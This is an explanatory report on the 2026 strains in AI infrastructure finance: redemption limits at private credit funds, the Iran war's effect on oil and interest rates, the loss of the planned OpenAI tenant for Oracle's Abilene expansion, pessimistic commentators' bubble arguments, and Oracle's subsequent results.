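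BlackRock limited withdrawals from its $26 billion HPS Corporate Lending Fund, which it had acquired the previous year when it bought the private credit firm HPS for $12 billion. Investors asked to redeem 9.3% of the shares, or about $1.2 billion, and the fund paid 5%, or about $620 million. BlackRock's own shares fell 4.6% in early trading on 6 March, according to Bhandari's Reuters report.

The requests were larger relative to investors' own money than the $26 billion figure suggests. If 5% of the shares was worth $620 million, investors' own money in the fund was about $12.4 billion, and most of the rest was borrowed.

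The fund had enough money available to pay every investor who asked to withdraw. HPS Corporate Lending Fund (2026) reported more than $4.4 billion in cash and unused credit lines in its letter to shareholders. Borrowing the whole $1.2 billion would have raised its debt from about 1.0 to 1.2 times its investors' money, still within its target range of 1.0 to 1.25. The fund said it preferred to keep the capital for new loans because uncertain periods had often produced the best opportunities. It still took in more than it paid out that quarter, raising about $840 million, including distributions that investors reinvested.

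A withdrawal limit is partly reassuring to a company that hopes to borrow from such a fund, because it keeps money available to lend. A drop in new investment is more worrying, because withdrawal limits cannot prevent it.

### Why AI made investors want to leave

Software companies had borrowed heavily from these funds. Lenders liked software companies because their customers pay regular subscriptions. The loans grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion, or 19% of all direct lending, by the end of 2025, according to *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. If AI lets customers write their own software or do without it, they may cancel their subscriptions before the borrower has repaid the loan.

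Axios' *Private credit woes could become data center difficulties* traces the withdrawals to late January 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released plug-ins for its Claude models that seemed able to automate legal and other office work. Software shares fell sharply, and investors began to worry about the funds that had lent to software companies.

But the worry began before the plug-ins. The BIS dates the fall in software shares from October 2025, and by February they had lost almost 30%. Shares in listed BDCs fell about 10% over the same period, and those with the most software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than those with the fewest. That gap is fairly small, so investors must have had other concerns as well. Bhandari mentions the 2025 bankruptcies of an auto parts supplier and a subprime auto lender, which had cost some private lenders money.

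Investors in non-traded funds had another reason to ask for their money back. Listed BDCs' share prices fell further below the stated value of their loans per share, but non-traded funds still bought back shares at the stated value because they had no market price. Investors who thought the stated value was too high could leave at a good price, at the expense of those who stayed.

The war probably played little part in the first requests, because Blackstone had received its requests by 3 March, three days after the war began.

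Software borrowers mostly kept paying. Blue Owl Technology Finance Corp., which lends to technology companies, no longer counted on full payment of software loans worth 0.1% of its portfolio, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report from October. But a company can pay interest for years and still be unable to refinance the loan when it comes due. Blue Owl's managers expected that risk to become more important around 2028.

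### Withdrawals after March

Redemption requests kept rising in the spring. Investors in the BlackRock fund asked to redeem 13.3% of its shares in the second quarter, and the fund again paid out 5% (Nicholson, 2026, *HPS Corporate Lending Fund Sees Q2 Redemption Requests Jump to 13.3%*).

Some of those investors were asking for the second time, because the fund does not carry unpaid requests over to the next quarter. In the first quarter, it left requests for 4.3% of its shares unpaid, equal to about 4.5% of the shares that remained. Even if all the investors with unpaid requests asked again, repeat requests would make up only about a third of the 13.3%. The rest came from investors who had not asked in the first quarter, or who asked for more than they wanted because they expected to receive only a fraction.

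By the third quarter, redemption requests were falling at most of the large funds, including the BlackRock fund (KSL's *BlackRock private credit fund redemption requests ease in third quarter*). Requests at Blue Owl's two non-traded funds fell from a record $5.4 billion in the first quarter to $4.7 billion in the second and $4.2 billion in the third, and Blue Owl said that most of the requests at the larger fund were repeats. At the smaller fund, which specializes in technology, investors still asked to redeem 39% of the shares.

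Figures for 19 non-traded funds, compiled by the investment bank Robert A. Stanger, show the same trend. Investors asked to withdraw $13.8 billion in the third quarter, or 11.5% of the funds' net assets, down from 12.7% in the second. The funds paid about 40% of the amount requested and left $8.2 billion unpaid, according to HedgeCo.Net's *KKR's K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests* (2026).

At Blackstone's fund, redemption requests fell from about 10% of shares in the third quarter to about 9% in the fourth, and this time the fund kept to its 5% limit (中金在线's *黑石旗下750亿美元私人信用基金赎回请求回落 新份额销售依然滞后* (2026)). More than half of the 9% could have been repeat requests.

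New investment was slower to recover. Blackstone's fund attracted $2 billion in the first quarter but only about $750 million in the third, when its net outflow was about 3% (BNN Bloomberg (2026)). The fund shrank from $82 billion to $74.5 billion over the year. Evercore analyst Glenn Schorr thought weak sales of new shares might now be a more lasting problem for these funds than withdrawals.

### Could AI cut off its own funding?

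Axios pointed out that AI might indirectly reduce lending to the data centers that run it. AI had lowered the value of the software loans that private credit funds held, so investors were withdrawing their money, and the funds might then have to lend less. Blue Owl had signed a $30 billion deal with Meta in late 2025 for a Louisiana campus, and Axios listed Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and TPG among the other private lenders in data center deals.

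Technology companies had come to rely on such lenders partly to keep debt off their own accounts. The BIS describes a typical arrangement, much like the one at the first Abilene campus, in which a separate company owns the data center and borrows against the tenant's long lease. The technology company often takes a minority stake and may guarantee some of the debt. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the lease commits the tenant to payments much like those on a loan.

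The first part of the circle clearly happened, as investors withdrew because of software and at least one very large fund shrank. The BIS found that private dealmaking had fallen well below its earlier peak by mid-March.

It is less clear that data centers lost much funding. Most of the funds under pressure lend individual investors' money to ordinary companies. Business development companies of all kinds make only about a fifth of direct loans in the United States. Many data center loans come from banks, insurers and funds whose investors can't ask for their money back each quarter. At the first Abilene campus, for example, JPMorgan provided the loans, and Blue Owl invested through its real estate funds.

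The amounts were also small compared with AI financing. The 19 funds in Stanger's figures paid out about $5.6 billion in the third quarter. If every fund had borrowed a dollar for each dollar of investors' money, as the BlackRock fund did, and kept that ratio, their lending would have shrunk by about $11 billion, before counting new investment. That is less than the $15 billion cost of the first Abilene campus, and only part of the money would have gone to data centers. Amazon sold $50 billion of bonds in the second week of March, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Contagion Channels Open Up as War Escalates* (2026).

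Fund managers might even have come to prefer data centers, since a manager worried about software can reduce the risk by lending against a building leased to Microsoft instead. Crusoe signed about 2.5 GW of deals with Microsoft and Meta between March and June, which is consistent with this. In August, Nvidia announced its $500 billion financing plan with six asset managers, so at least some large managers still wanted to finance AI. But the plan may also mean that some developers could no longer raise enough money without Nvidia's help.

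These deals are indirect evidence, because they do not show how much private credit funds lent to data centers. They suggest that lending had not frozen generally, but smaller developers and neoclouds with weaker tenants could still have had trouble borrowing.

The strain could also reach data center finance through banks, if private credit funds bought fewer of their construction loans. But banks were already trying to sell loans tied to Oracle's leases in December, before the plug-ins or the war.

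### The war and the price of oil

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran responded by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, and declared the strait closed on 4 March. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through it.

Oil rose to nearly $120 a barrel on 9 March, then fell below $90 the same day. *Stocks stage massive upside reversal as oil plunges* (Roytburg, 2026) attributed the reversal to a phone interview in which President Trump suggested that the war might be winding down. American shares also recovered, and the S&P 500 had its best day in a month, according to Bloomberg's *Market Cracks Widen as War, AI and Credit Fears Collide at Once* (2026).

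The relief did not last. The table gives the price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Brent, per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Last trading day before the war | $72.48 |
| 6 March | Bloomberg's story on Abilene | $92.69 |
| 9 March | Trump suggests the war may end soon | nearly $120, then $88.43 |
| 27 March | Crusoe announces Microsoft's campus | $112.57 |
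| 30 April | Highest price of the year | $126 |
| 24 June | One week after a US–Iran agreement | $73.74 |
| 9 September | Largest wave of attacks on shipping | about $101 |
| 2 December | More attacks in the strait | $95.43 |

The June agreement broke down within weeks. In September, Iran and the United States were both hitting tankers (Somasekhar, *Brent crude oil rises above $100 a barrel*, 2026). By early December, after a new round of attacks, oil still cost about a third more than before the war (AsiaOne, *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns*, 2026). Traffic through the strait had largely recovered, however, and analysts at the bank ING expected a growing oil surplus in 2027 (Ship & Bunker, *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact*, 2026).

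### From oil to interest rates

Expensive oil affects a Texas data center mainly through interest rates. It has little direct effect on running costs, because American power plants burn very little oil. But it raises the price of fuel, transport and many other goods. If inflation rises, the Federal Reserve is less likely to cut its short-term rate and may raise it. Investors also want higher yields on long-term bonds, since inflation reduces what the bonds' future payments will buy.

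Within days of the start of the war, investors began to push back the date when they expected American rate cuts, the BIS reported on 16 March. The effect on long-term borrowing was still small, and long-term American yields changed little over the quarter as a whole.

On a $10 billion project loan, slightly larger than the loans for the first Abilene campus, a rate increase of one percentage point adds $100 million a year in interest while the borrower owes the full amount. The next table is based on repaying the loan in equal annual installments over 15 years, roughly the length of Oracle's lease. Crusoe expected to pay about 6% on its AMD-backed loan.

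| | At 6% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | $1.03 billion | $1.10 billion |
| Total interest over 15 years | $5.4 billion | $6.5 billion |

The annual payment rises by $68 million. This is less than the first year's extra interest because the borrower owes less each year. Over the whole loan, the extra percentage point costs just over $1 billion.

A difference of $68 million would matter little to OpenAI. It would pay about $16 billion a year for a 1.2 GW campus at the price per gigawatt in the 4.5 GW agreement, and $68 million is less than half a percent of that. The interest rate on borrowing for the chips matters more. Oracle planned to spend roughly $40 billion on chips for the first campus, and one percentage point of interest on that amount is $400 million in the first year.

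Higher rates affect the building's owners more. If they put in $5 billion of their own money alongside the $10 billion loan, an extra cost of $68 million a year lowers their annual return by about 1.4 percentage points. Once the rent is fixed, they can't pass that cost on to the tenant. Nobody had signed a lease for the Abilene expansion, so Crusoe could still have asked for a higher rent. Higher rates could have made the negotiations harder, but an increase of one point would probably not have ruined an otherwise worthwhile project.

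Oracle had little immediate exposure because it had sold its $25 billion of bonds almost four weeks before the war and planned no more bond sales that year.

Borrowing became much more expensive later in 2026. By October, long-term Treasury yields had reached their highest level in two decades (Chavez-Dreyfuss and Matthews, *Analysis-Fed highlights economic strength but muddies outlook for Treasuries*, 2026). The 10-year yield, a common benchmark for pricing long-term loans, fell from 5.29% at the end of September to 4.94% a month later (EconoTimes, *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October*, 2026).

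The war was probably only part of the reason borrowing costs rose. The Fed described the economy as strong and investment as robust. Data centers accounted for some of that investment, so the AI boom may have helped raise its own borrowing costs. Revell (2026), in *Federal Reserve makes interest rate decision ahead of midterms*, reported that the Fed left its rate unchanged on 28 October despite persistent inflation.

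*Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that by the end of November investors expected the Fed to raise its rate, while the 10-year yield was falling. A Fed increase would make data center construction loans more expensive, because they often have floating rates that follow the Fed's. The lower 10-year yield would make long-term loans on finished data centers a little cheaper.

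### Supplies and Gulf money

The war also disrupted supplies of aluminum, which goes into electrical equipment, and helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which imports nearly all of its fuel. A long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could therefore have delayed chips and raised construction costs.

The war had no obvious effect on chip deliveries to Abilene. Deliveries were slow from March to May, when the strait was mostly closed, but Oracle was also waiting for Crusoe to finish the buildings. They nearly doubled from June to August, although attacks on ships continued throughout the summer.

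Gulf governments are important investors in AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first backers of Stargate, and OpenAI and Oracle were involved in a Stargate campus planned in the United Arab Emirates. Early in the war, Iran fired missiles at American bases in the Emirates, Qatar and Bahrain. Lenders and insurers charge more for data centers near a war, and a government that can't export its oil may need to keep its money at home.

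The loss of oil income was probably temporary. By mid-October, Middle Eastern oil exports slightly exceeded their pre-war level, counting routes that avoid the strait, and prices were well above February's. The physical danger remained, but it could have helped Abilene by making American sites look safer.

### Did either strain affect the Abilene decision?

The war came too late to explain OpenAI's decision, and probably Oracle's as well. Bloomberg did not mention it as a factor.

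Private credit is a more plausible influence than the war, because its troubles started earlier and Bloomberg's sources said that financing had complicated the talks. Blue Owl, Oracle's landlord at the first campus, had declined to fund the Michigan project in December. But the sources did not name a lender that had refused to finance the expansion, or say that withdrawals from any fund had affected it. Oracle's own debts could have made lenders cautious even if no investor had tried to withdraw money from a private credit fund.

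Higher oil prices and strain in private credit did not prevent a large Microsoft project on the same land three weeks later. On the day Crusoe announced the deal, oil cost about $20 a barrel more than on the day of Bloomberg's story, and private credit funds were still limiting withdrawals. But Microsoft had much stronger finances than Oracle and did not need OpenAI as a customer, so lenders may have been willing to offer it terms they would not have offered Oracle.

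## Why did some commentators think the AI spending boom was breaking?

Some commentators took the Abilene news as a sign that customers no longer wanted so much AI computing, or that lenders no longer wanted to finance it. Several of them had been expecting trouble for months and saw a flagship project without a tenant as the start of it. By the end of March 2026, the evidence supported only the narrower conclusion that lenders were probably wary of Oracle, and there was little sign that demand was weakening.

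### The post of 6 March

On the day of the Bloomberg story, the markets blogger quoththeraven wrote that a big AI spending deal had "officially started to unravel", and asked in the post's subtitle whether the bubble in AI capital spending had just burst. The post, *AI*, appeared in the Substack newsletter QTR's Fringe Finance.

The blogger argued that the boom depended on one assumption, that demand for computing was so strong that builders could barely keep up. A huge site in search of a tenant didn't fit that assumption. To the blogger, OpenAI's "changing needs" probably meant that someone had checked the numbers and found that the project no longer made sense with interest rates well above zero. Nvidia's deposit made matters look worse, because the chip supplier was helping to pay for a building so that somebody would buy its chips.

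In this argument, the war and private credit were reasons for investors to be nervous, not causes of the decision at Abilene. The day began with news that BlackRock was limiting withdrawals, and share prices slipped after Bloomberg's headline appeared at about 3 p.m. in New York. The blogger thought the market could probably cope with any one of the three problems, but perhaps not all of them at once.

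The blogger also conceded that "it's not a catastrophe," because construction at Abilene was continuing, the 4.5 GW agreement was intact and the companies were pursuing other sites. The blogger added that demand might even grow as fast as the industry assumed. The phrase "first real crack" appears only in a question at the end of the post.

These concessions make the argument about demand much weaker. If OpenAI had not reduced its order with Oracle, the empty site showed only that OpenAI did not want the capacity in Abilene. The late selling adds little support, since traders had good reason not to hold shares over a weekend during a war.

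A reader replied with a more general theory from the Austrian school of economics, which holds that when central banks keep interest rates too low, companies start projects that will pay off only many years later, and many of these stop making sense once rates rise. The theory fits the AI boom poorly because most of the boom came after the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023.

### Other pessimists had different reasons

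CNBC and Tom's Hardware had both raised the concern that chips become outdated faster than companies can build data centers. This could hurt Oracle, which owns the Blackwell chips at the first campus, even if demand stays strong. But a company that turns down a site because it wants better chips still wants computing capacity.

Ed Zitron, who had called the supposed insider's post a fake, doubted that OpenAI could pay its bills. In late March, he wrote in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* (2026) that the AI bubble was built on "a vague sense of inevitability". About a month later, he gave figures in *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*. OpenAI expected to lose more than $167 billion by the end of 2028. Besides the $300 billion for Oracle, it had promised $250 billion to Microsoft, $138 billion to Amazon, $22.4 billion to CoreWeave and $20 billion to the chipmaker Cerebras. Zitron calculated that OpenAI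 would need $852 billion in revenue and new funding through 2030 to cover its computing costs.

OpenAI's forecasts imply revenue of roughly $630 billion from 2026 through 2030, if it grows at a steady rate. That would leave about $220 billion to raise, and the $110 billion funding round in February would supply half of it if Amazon's conditions were met. Raising $220 billion would be a lot for OpenAI, but not impossible. However, if revenue were only half the forecast, the gap would be more than $500 billion. Zitron's total may be too high, since OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 and some of its commitments run longer or have no stated end date.

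Zitron also estimated that Oracle's 7.1 GW of planned capacity for OpenAI would cost $340 billion and bring in about $75 billion a year. Oracle would need four and a half years of that revenue to recover the cost, before paying for electricity or interest, and its contract with OpenAI lasts only five years. But by the TD Cowen estimates that Zitron cites, about a third of the $340 billion is for constructing buildings that belong to Oracle's landlords. Oracle pays for those buildings over time through rent, so it doesn't have to recover their full cost from its first contract. It will, however, need a renewal or another customer when that contract ends.

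Zitron's sources said the first Abilene campus could not be finished before April 2027. That now looks too pessimistic, because Oracle said in November 2026 that the campus was nearly complete.

The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thought the industry was building too much. *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes an essay in which he compared Nvidia to Cisco, the leading supplier of network equipment during the dot-com boom. Cisco's shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000, then lost more than 80% of their value. Burry's fund had bet against Nvidia's shares that month, so he had a financial interest in the comparison. He restated his position in *Foundations* (Burry, 2026) on 3 March, three days before the Abilene story.

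Quoththeraven cited Burry, who compared AI to the building of internet fiber. Telecom companies spent more than $100 billion on fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s because they expected internet traffic to grow explosively, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Traffic did grow, but the companies had laid far more cable than they needed, and much of it went unused for years.

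Chips don't last as long as fiber. Bryant (2025), in *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry’s Fears*, gives them a useful life of perhaps five years. Their owners have less time to recover the money, which makes overbuilding more dangerous. But a glut of chips might end sooner, because surplus chips would go out of date, while unused fiber could still be used once there were customers for it.

Burry also accused the big technology companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) replied in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* that a chip doesn't stop earning money when Nvidia releases a better one. Customers could still rent Nvidia's V100, which came out in 2017. Cloud companies were removing some older chips that still worked to free up power and space for newer ones, which suggests they were short of data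 centers rather than customers.

Strong demand today does not prove Burry wrong. Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, points out that data centers take two to three years to build, so companies have to guess how much capacity they will need. They would rather waste some money than fall behind their competitors, so each has a reason to build too much. They would then compete for every available site until too many data centers opened at once. Microsoft's quick move into Abilene is equally consistent with overbuilding and with a healthy market.

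Burry's prediction is also hard to test because it has no date. In *Short Thoughts May 10, 2026*, Burry (2026) admitted he had become "the boy who cried wolf", but added that the wolf does come in the end.

Jefferies, an investment bank, was more worried about how companies were paying for AI. For three years it had avoided calling AI a bubble because most of the capital spending came from companies' own cash, according to The Tribune. By 2026, private credit was funding more of that spending. AI-related companies already owed private lenders over $200 billion, and the Bank for International Settlements thought the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

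Jefferies warned that the boom might peak in 2026 and cited the Iran war as a further danger, according to AllMind's undated summary, *US AI spending peak may arrive this year, Jefferies warns*. But a different Jefferies report, described by Asianet Newsable, put AI capex by the big American technology companies at about $700 billion in 2026 and $800 billion in 2027. The two are compatible if Jefferies meant a peak in growth. An increase from $700 billion to $800 billion is only 14%, whereas *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) estimates growth of about 70% in 2026 for the four largest spenders.

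### SoftBank's bridge loan

Earlier on 6 March, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank was seeking a bridge loan of up to $40 billion, mostly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. A bridge loan funds a company until it can sell assets or arrange longer-term financing. This one would last about 12 months and be SoftBank's largest loan solely in dollars (Bloomberg, *SoftBank Seeks Record Loan of Up to $40 Billion for OpenAI Stake*, 2026).

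The loan gave pessimists another reason to worry about Oracle. SoftBank had promised OpenAI $30 billion, about half of what OpenAI would owe Oracle in an average year of their 4.5 GW agreement. If SoftBank could not borrow the money, OpenAI might have less to pay Oracle, which had its own debts and rent to cover.

SoftBank signed an unsecured loan for the full $40 billion on 27 March, the day Crusoe announced Microsoft's campus, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The lenders were JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks. All five were willing to lend on those terms a month into a war, so credit for AI was clearly still available. But they were relying on SoftBank's finances as a whole, not just on OpenAI. SoftBank also has to repay or replace the loan by 25 March 2027, long before most of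 OpenAI's new data centers will have earned much.

### Does the argument work?

The commentators emphasized different dangers. Put together, their case that Abilene marked a turning point goes roughly like this:

1. A flagship expansion lost its tenant.
2. It lost the tenant because demand had weakened, or because lenders would not finance the project on acceptable terms.
3. Oracle and OpenAI are typical of the companies behind the boom, or important enough to bring the others down.
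4. No other company has both the need and the money to take their place.
5. Therefore demand or finance for AI is failing, and spending will soon fall.

The expansion lost its intended tenant, although Oracle had never signed a lease. According to Zitron, Elon Musk's xAI was originally going to use the first Abilene campus, but Musk pulled out because he thought Oracle was moving too slowly. That campus went ahead for OpenAI instead, so losing one customer did not mean nobody wanted the computing power.

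There is little evidence that weak demand caused the 2026 withdrawal either. The Information's Anissa Gardizy concluded that demand was not cooling, and Oracle would have had little reason to keep negotiating for another customer if it thought the computers would sit idle.

The evidence about financing is stronger. Bloomberg's sources had said financing complicated the talks. In April, according to Zitron, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft got the site because lenders were uncomfortable providing more money for capacity that would go to Oracle. This would explain why Oracle pursued the expansion for weeks and then suddenly dropped it.

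If the report is right, it is mainly evidence about Oracle. The lenders may have doubted Oracle's ability to pay, or they may already have held too many loans that depended on it. Banks had been trying to sell such loans since December. Either way, a developer with a different tenant could still build on the same land.

Oracle's heavy debts made it unusual among the five largest AI spenders. It was also the first of them whose capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow.

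The other four companies may later face the problem Oracle had in March. Epoch AI found that capex at the five companies was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by only 23%. If those trends continued, Amazon would reach the same point in 2026, Alphabet and Meta in 2027, and Microsoft in 2028. However, the companies could slow their spending before then, and most of them can borrow more easily than Oracle.

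OpenAI could also cause trouble well beyond Oracle. The commitments in Zitron's list, together with Oracle's agreement, total about $730 billion. If OpenAI could not pay, five suppliers would lose expected revenue at once, and each might cut its own spending. This risk is a good reason to take the pessimists seriously, but OpenAI would have to miss payments or cut its orders substantially for it to happen, and at Abilene it only chose a different location.

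The claim that nobody could replace Oracle and OpenAI was wrong. Meta was already considering the site when Bloomberg published its story, and Microsoft took it within three weeks. Two days after the story, Dubach wrote that the four largest spenders were on track for $610 billion to $665 billion of capital spending in 2026.

Developers could also still borrow for data centers with Oracle as a tenant. At about the same time, the developer Applied Digital sold bonds at a yield of about 7.2% for a North Dakota data center that an Oracle subsidiary had leased for 15 years. The previous November, it had paid 10% on another bond issue, according to PFI. (PFI swaps the coupon and yield of the newer bonds, since a five-year bond with a 6.75% coupon sold at 98 yields 7.2%.) The comparison is rough because Applied Digital used the older bonds to repay bank debt. But yields should have risen if investors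 had become unwilling to finance AI, and they fell by almost three percentage points.

Oracle also found financing for its Michigan campus after Blue Owl declined to fund it. The world's biggest bond fund provided the money, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund*. Oracle could no longer count on its usual lenders for every project, but it could find others.

The Abilene news supported a narrower worry about how much more Oracle could build with outside money, but it did not show that demand or financing for AI in general was failing. Burry's and Zitron's longer-term predictions could still come true, because neither depends on what happened at Abilene.

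Some investors thought a little restraint in spending would be healthy. One member of the Motley Fool's discussion board wrote, in a post titled *First crack in AI data center boom*, that the news was bad for the economy but good for the hyperscalers' shares, because their capital spending needed restraint. Another member suggested that the first data centers might make money while the last ones to open defaulted, which would give lenders reason to be careful.

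If companies are building too much, spending less now would make a later crash less severe, but the Abilene decision did not reduce the total. OpenAI was putting its capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then planned at least as much on the site as Oracle and OpenAI had, so the industry ended up with more planned data centers than before.

### The false alarm of February 2025

Investors had a similar scare a year earlier, when Microsoft was pulling back on data centers. On 21 February 2025, analysts at TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had canceled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of data center capacity. They said it had also let agreements for more than 1 GW expire and walked away from several smaller deals. The analysts initially guessed that Microsoft had more capacity than it needed, but stressed that this was only their interpretation.

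The report that Microsoft had canceled leases also came at a bad time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that it said rivaled American ones at a fraction of the cost, and investors were asking whether AI needed so many data centers. Shares in Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy, which sell electrical equipment, fell after the report, according to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025).

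By Monday, the analysts had a different explanation. They said OpenAI was moving its business from Microsoft to other suppliers, including Oracle, so the effect on demand for leased data centers was "net neutral". The technology writer Siegler agreed in *AI Data Center Demand Isn't Collapsing, It's Shifting*.

In March 2025, TD Cowen raised its estimate of the projects Microsoft had abandoned to 2 GW. It still thought Microsoft had more capacity than Microsoft's own demand forecast required. But *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025) reported that Google was taking over capacity Microsoft had given up abroad, and Meta was doing the same in the United States. The Decoder, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the 2 GW consisted only of non-binding letters of intent. Like Oracle at Abilene, Microsoft had given up plans, not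 finalized leases. SemiAnalysis considered Microsoft's freeze on 1.5 GW of its own construction more important.

The analysts were right that Microsoft had become cautious. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, slowed spending in late 2024 because she doubted the company's internal projections, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft CFO’s AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026). But Microsoft's caution did not mean the whole industry needed less data center capacity.

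Microsoft turned out to need more capacity, too. In October 2025 it reported quarterly capex of $34.9 billion and expected to be short of capacity until at least June 2026. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," Hood told analysts on the earnings call (Microsoft, 2025). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon had taken sites that Microsoft gave up. Microsoft was now renting computing power from neoclouds and reselling it to its own customers at a smaller profit.

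In January 2026, Microsoft's shares fell nearly 5% after it reported slower cloud growth and a continuing shortage of capacity, according to Fortune (2026). Investors now worried that it had too few data centers, though less than a year earlier they had worried about a surplus. Microsoft took the Abilene site in March.

This precedent is a good reason not to judge the whole market by one company's withdrawal. It does not show that every such alarm is false, since a real downturn would also start with cancellations. Microsoft could easily afford the leases it gave up, whereas Oracle may have wanted the Abilene expansion but been unable to finance it.

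The recovery after February 2025 also depended partly on OpenAI, which promised Microsoft another $250 billion in October 2025. A large share of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog in January 2026 came from OpenAI. If OpenAI cannot pay, some of the demand that made the 2025 alarm look false will disappear.

### What would a market-wide problem look like?

A few observations could help to distinguish trouble at Oracle or OpenAI from a general downturn.

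| What to watch | If the trouble is at one company | If it is market-wide |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that a tenant gives up | Another tenant takes them at a similar rent | They stay empty, or developers have to cut the rent |
| Cost of borrowing | Rises mainly for Oracle and projects that depend on it | Rises for most data center projects, relative to Treasury yields |
| Capex plans | One company cuts while the others keep spending | Several of the largest spenders cut at about the same time |
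| Price of renting chips | Holds up, allowing for the age of the chips | Falls sharply, even for the newest chips |
| Capacity that OpenAI doesn't take | Suppliers quickly resell it | Suppliers can't find other customers |

Rental prices should give the earliest warning because they can change within weeks. Capital spending responds more slowly, since companies keep paying for buildings and chips they ordered when they were more optimistic. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) likewise put the turning point at the moment "when scarcity turns to surplus".

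Microsoft's arrival at Abilene suggested that the problem was limited to one company. But Crusoe has not published the rent, so Microsoft may have gotten the site at a discount.

The same questions came up again in September 2026, when Oracle sent its force majeure notice in New Mexico. *Is Oracle the Bear Stearns of the AI Bubble?* (Baker, 2026) suggested that Oracle might have realized demand would never justify the cost, and might be using local opposition as an excuse to stop building. Baker, an economist, admitted having no inside information and accepted that the opposition was real. If Oracle gave up the site and another company took it despite the same opposition, that would suggest the problem was Oracle's. Baker's explanation would be much more convincing if Microsoft, Google and Meta also began looking for ways out of their projects.

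## What happened to Oracle after March 2026?

Oracle grew quickly after March 2026, but raising money for its data centers became more expensive. Its quarterly cloud infrastructure revenue rose by half in six months, from $4.9 billion to $7.4 billion. In November it sold $10 billion of new shares at $116 each, 24% below the closing price on the day of Bloomberg's Abilene story. It also sold $10 billion of bonds that month, at interest rates of up to 8.65%.

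### Two more quarters of results

Oracle reported its March to May results on 10 June and its June to August results on 10 September. The table compares them with the quarter Oracle reported in the week after the Abilene news. Figures are in billions of dollars, rounded.

| Quarter to the end of | Revenue | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Debt | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
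| February 2026 | 17.2 | 7.2 | 18.6 | −11.5 | 134.6 | 553 |
| May 2026 | 19.2 | 14.6 | 16.5 | −1.9 | 129.5 | 638 |
| August 2026 | 19.3 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 125.3 | 664 |

The results for September to November were not out by 5 December. Oracle published the same quarter's results on 10 December the year before.

Oracle's capital expenditure for the fiscal year ending in May was $55.7 billion, above the $50 billion it was still forecasting in March. It then spent $28.5 billion in the summer quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. It expects to spend up to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, according to The Standard's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates raising worries over growing debt*.

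The gap between spending and operating cash flow nevertheless looks much smaller than in February, mainly because some customers had started paying in advance. Oracle received $4.6 billion in large customer prepayments in the spring and $11.4 billion in the summer (Oracle 2026, cash flow tables). Without that money, free cash flow would have been about −$6.5 billion in the spring and −$16.8 billion in the summer, the largest gap of the three quarters.

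Counting the prepayments is reasonable because Oracle doesn't have to borrow that money. But Oracle would otherwise have collected the cash later, so when it delivers the computing power, it will record the prepaid amount as revenue without receiving new cash for it.

In March, Oracle's new contracts, in which customers prepay for chips or supply their own, looked like a small part of its business. By June, the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts was worth $75 billion, according to Oracle (2026). Oracle expects such customers to cover up to $25 billion of its capital expenditure in fiscal 2027, which would leave it to fund about $70 billion itself. It has not said that OpenAI is one of these customers.

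The debt fell because Oracle sold $20 billion of ordinary shares between June and August, the full amount it had authorized in February and had not begun to sell in March. Together with the quarter's profit, the sale raised shareholders' equity from $43.1 billion to $67.2 billion, and debt went from three times equity to a little under twice. November's bonds then brought the debt back to about $135 billion, unless Oracle repaid other loans in the meantime.

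Oracle's backlog kept growing, by $85 billion in the spring and $26 billion in the summer. OpenAI's $300 billion would be about 45% of the August total, down from at least 54% in February, though Oracle has presumably delivered a little of it by now. But in October, Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive in second half of fiscal* (2026) described Oracle as relying heavily on a single loss-making company.

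The cost of the buildout was also starting to affect Oracle's profits. Depreciation more than doubled in a year, to $3.2 billion in the summer quarter, and will rise much further, since Oracle was spending nine times that amount on new equipment. The cost of running its cloud and software business rose 77%, faster than cloud revenue (62%). Operating income still rose 57% to $6.7 billion, partly because Oracle spent less on staff.

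### The job cuts

Oracle credited its record adjusted profit in the spring partly to "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter", which suggests many of the layoffs planned in March happened before June. Restructuring costs were $94 million in the summer, down from $415 million a year earlier, so Oracle had probably recorded most of the severance pay by then.

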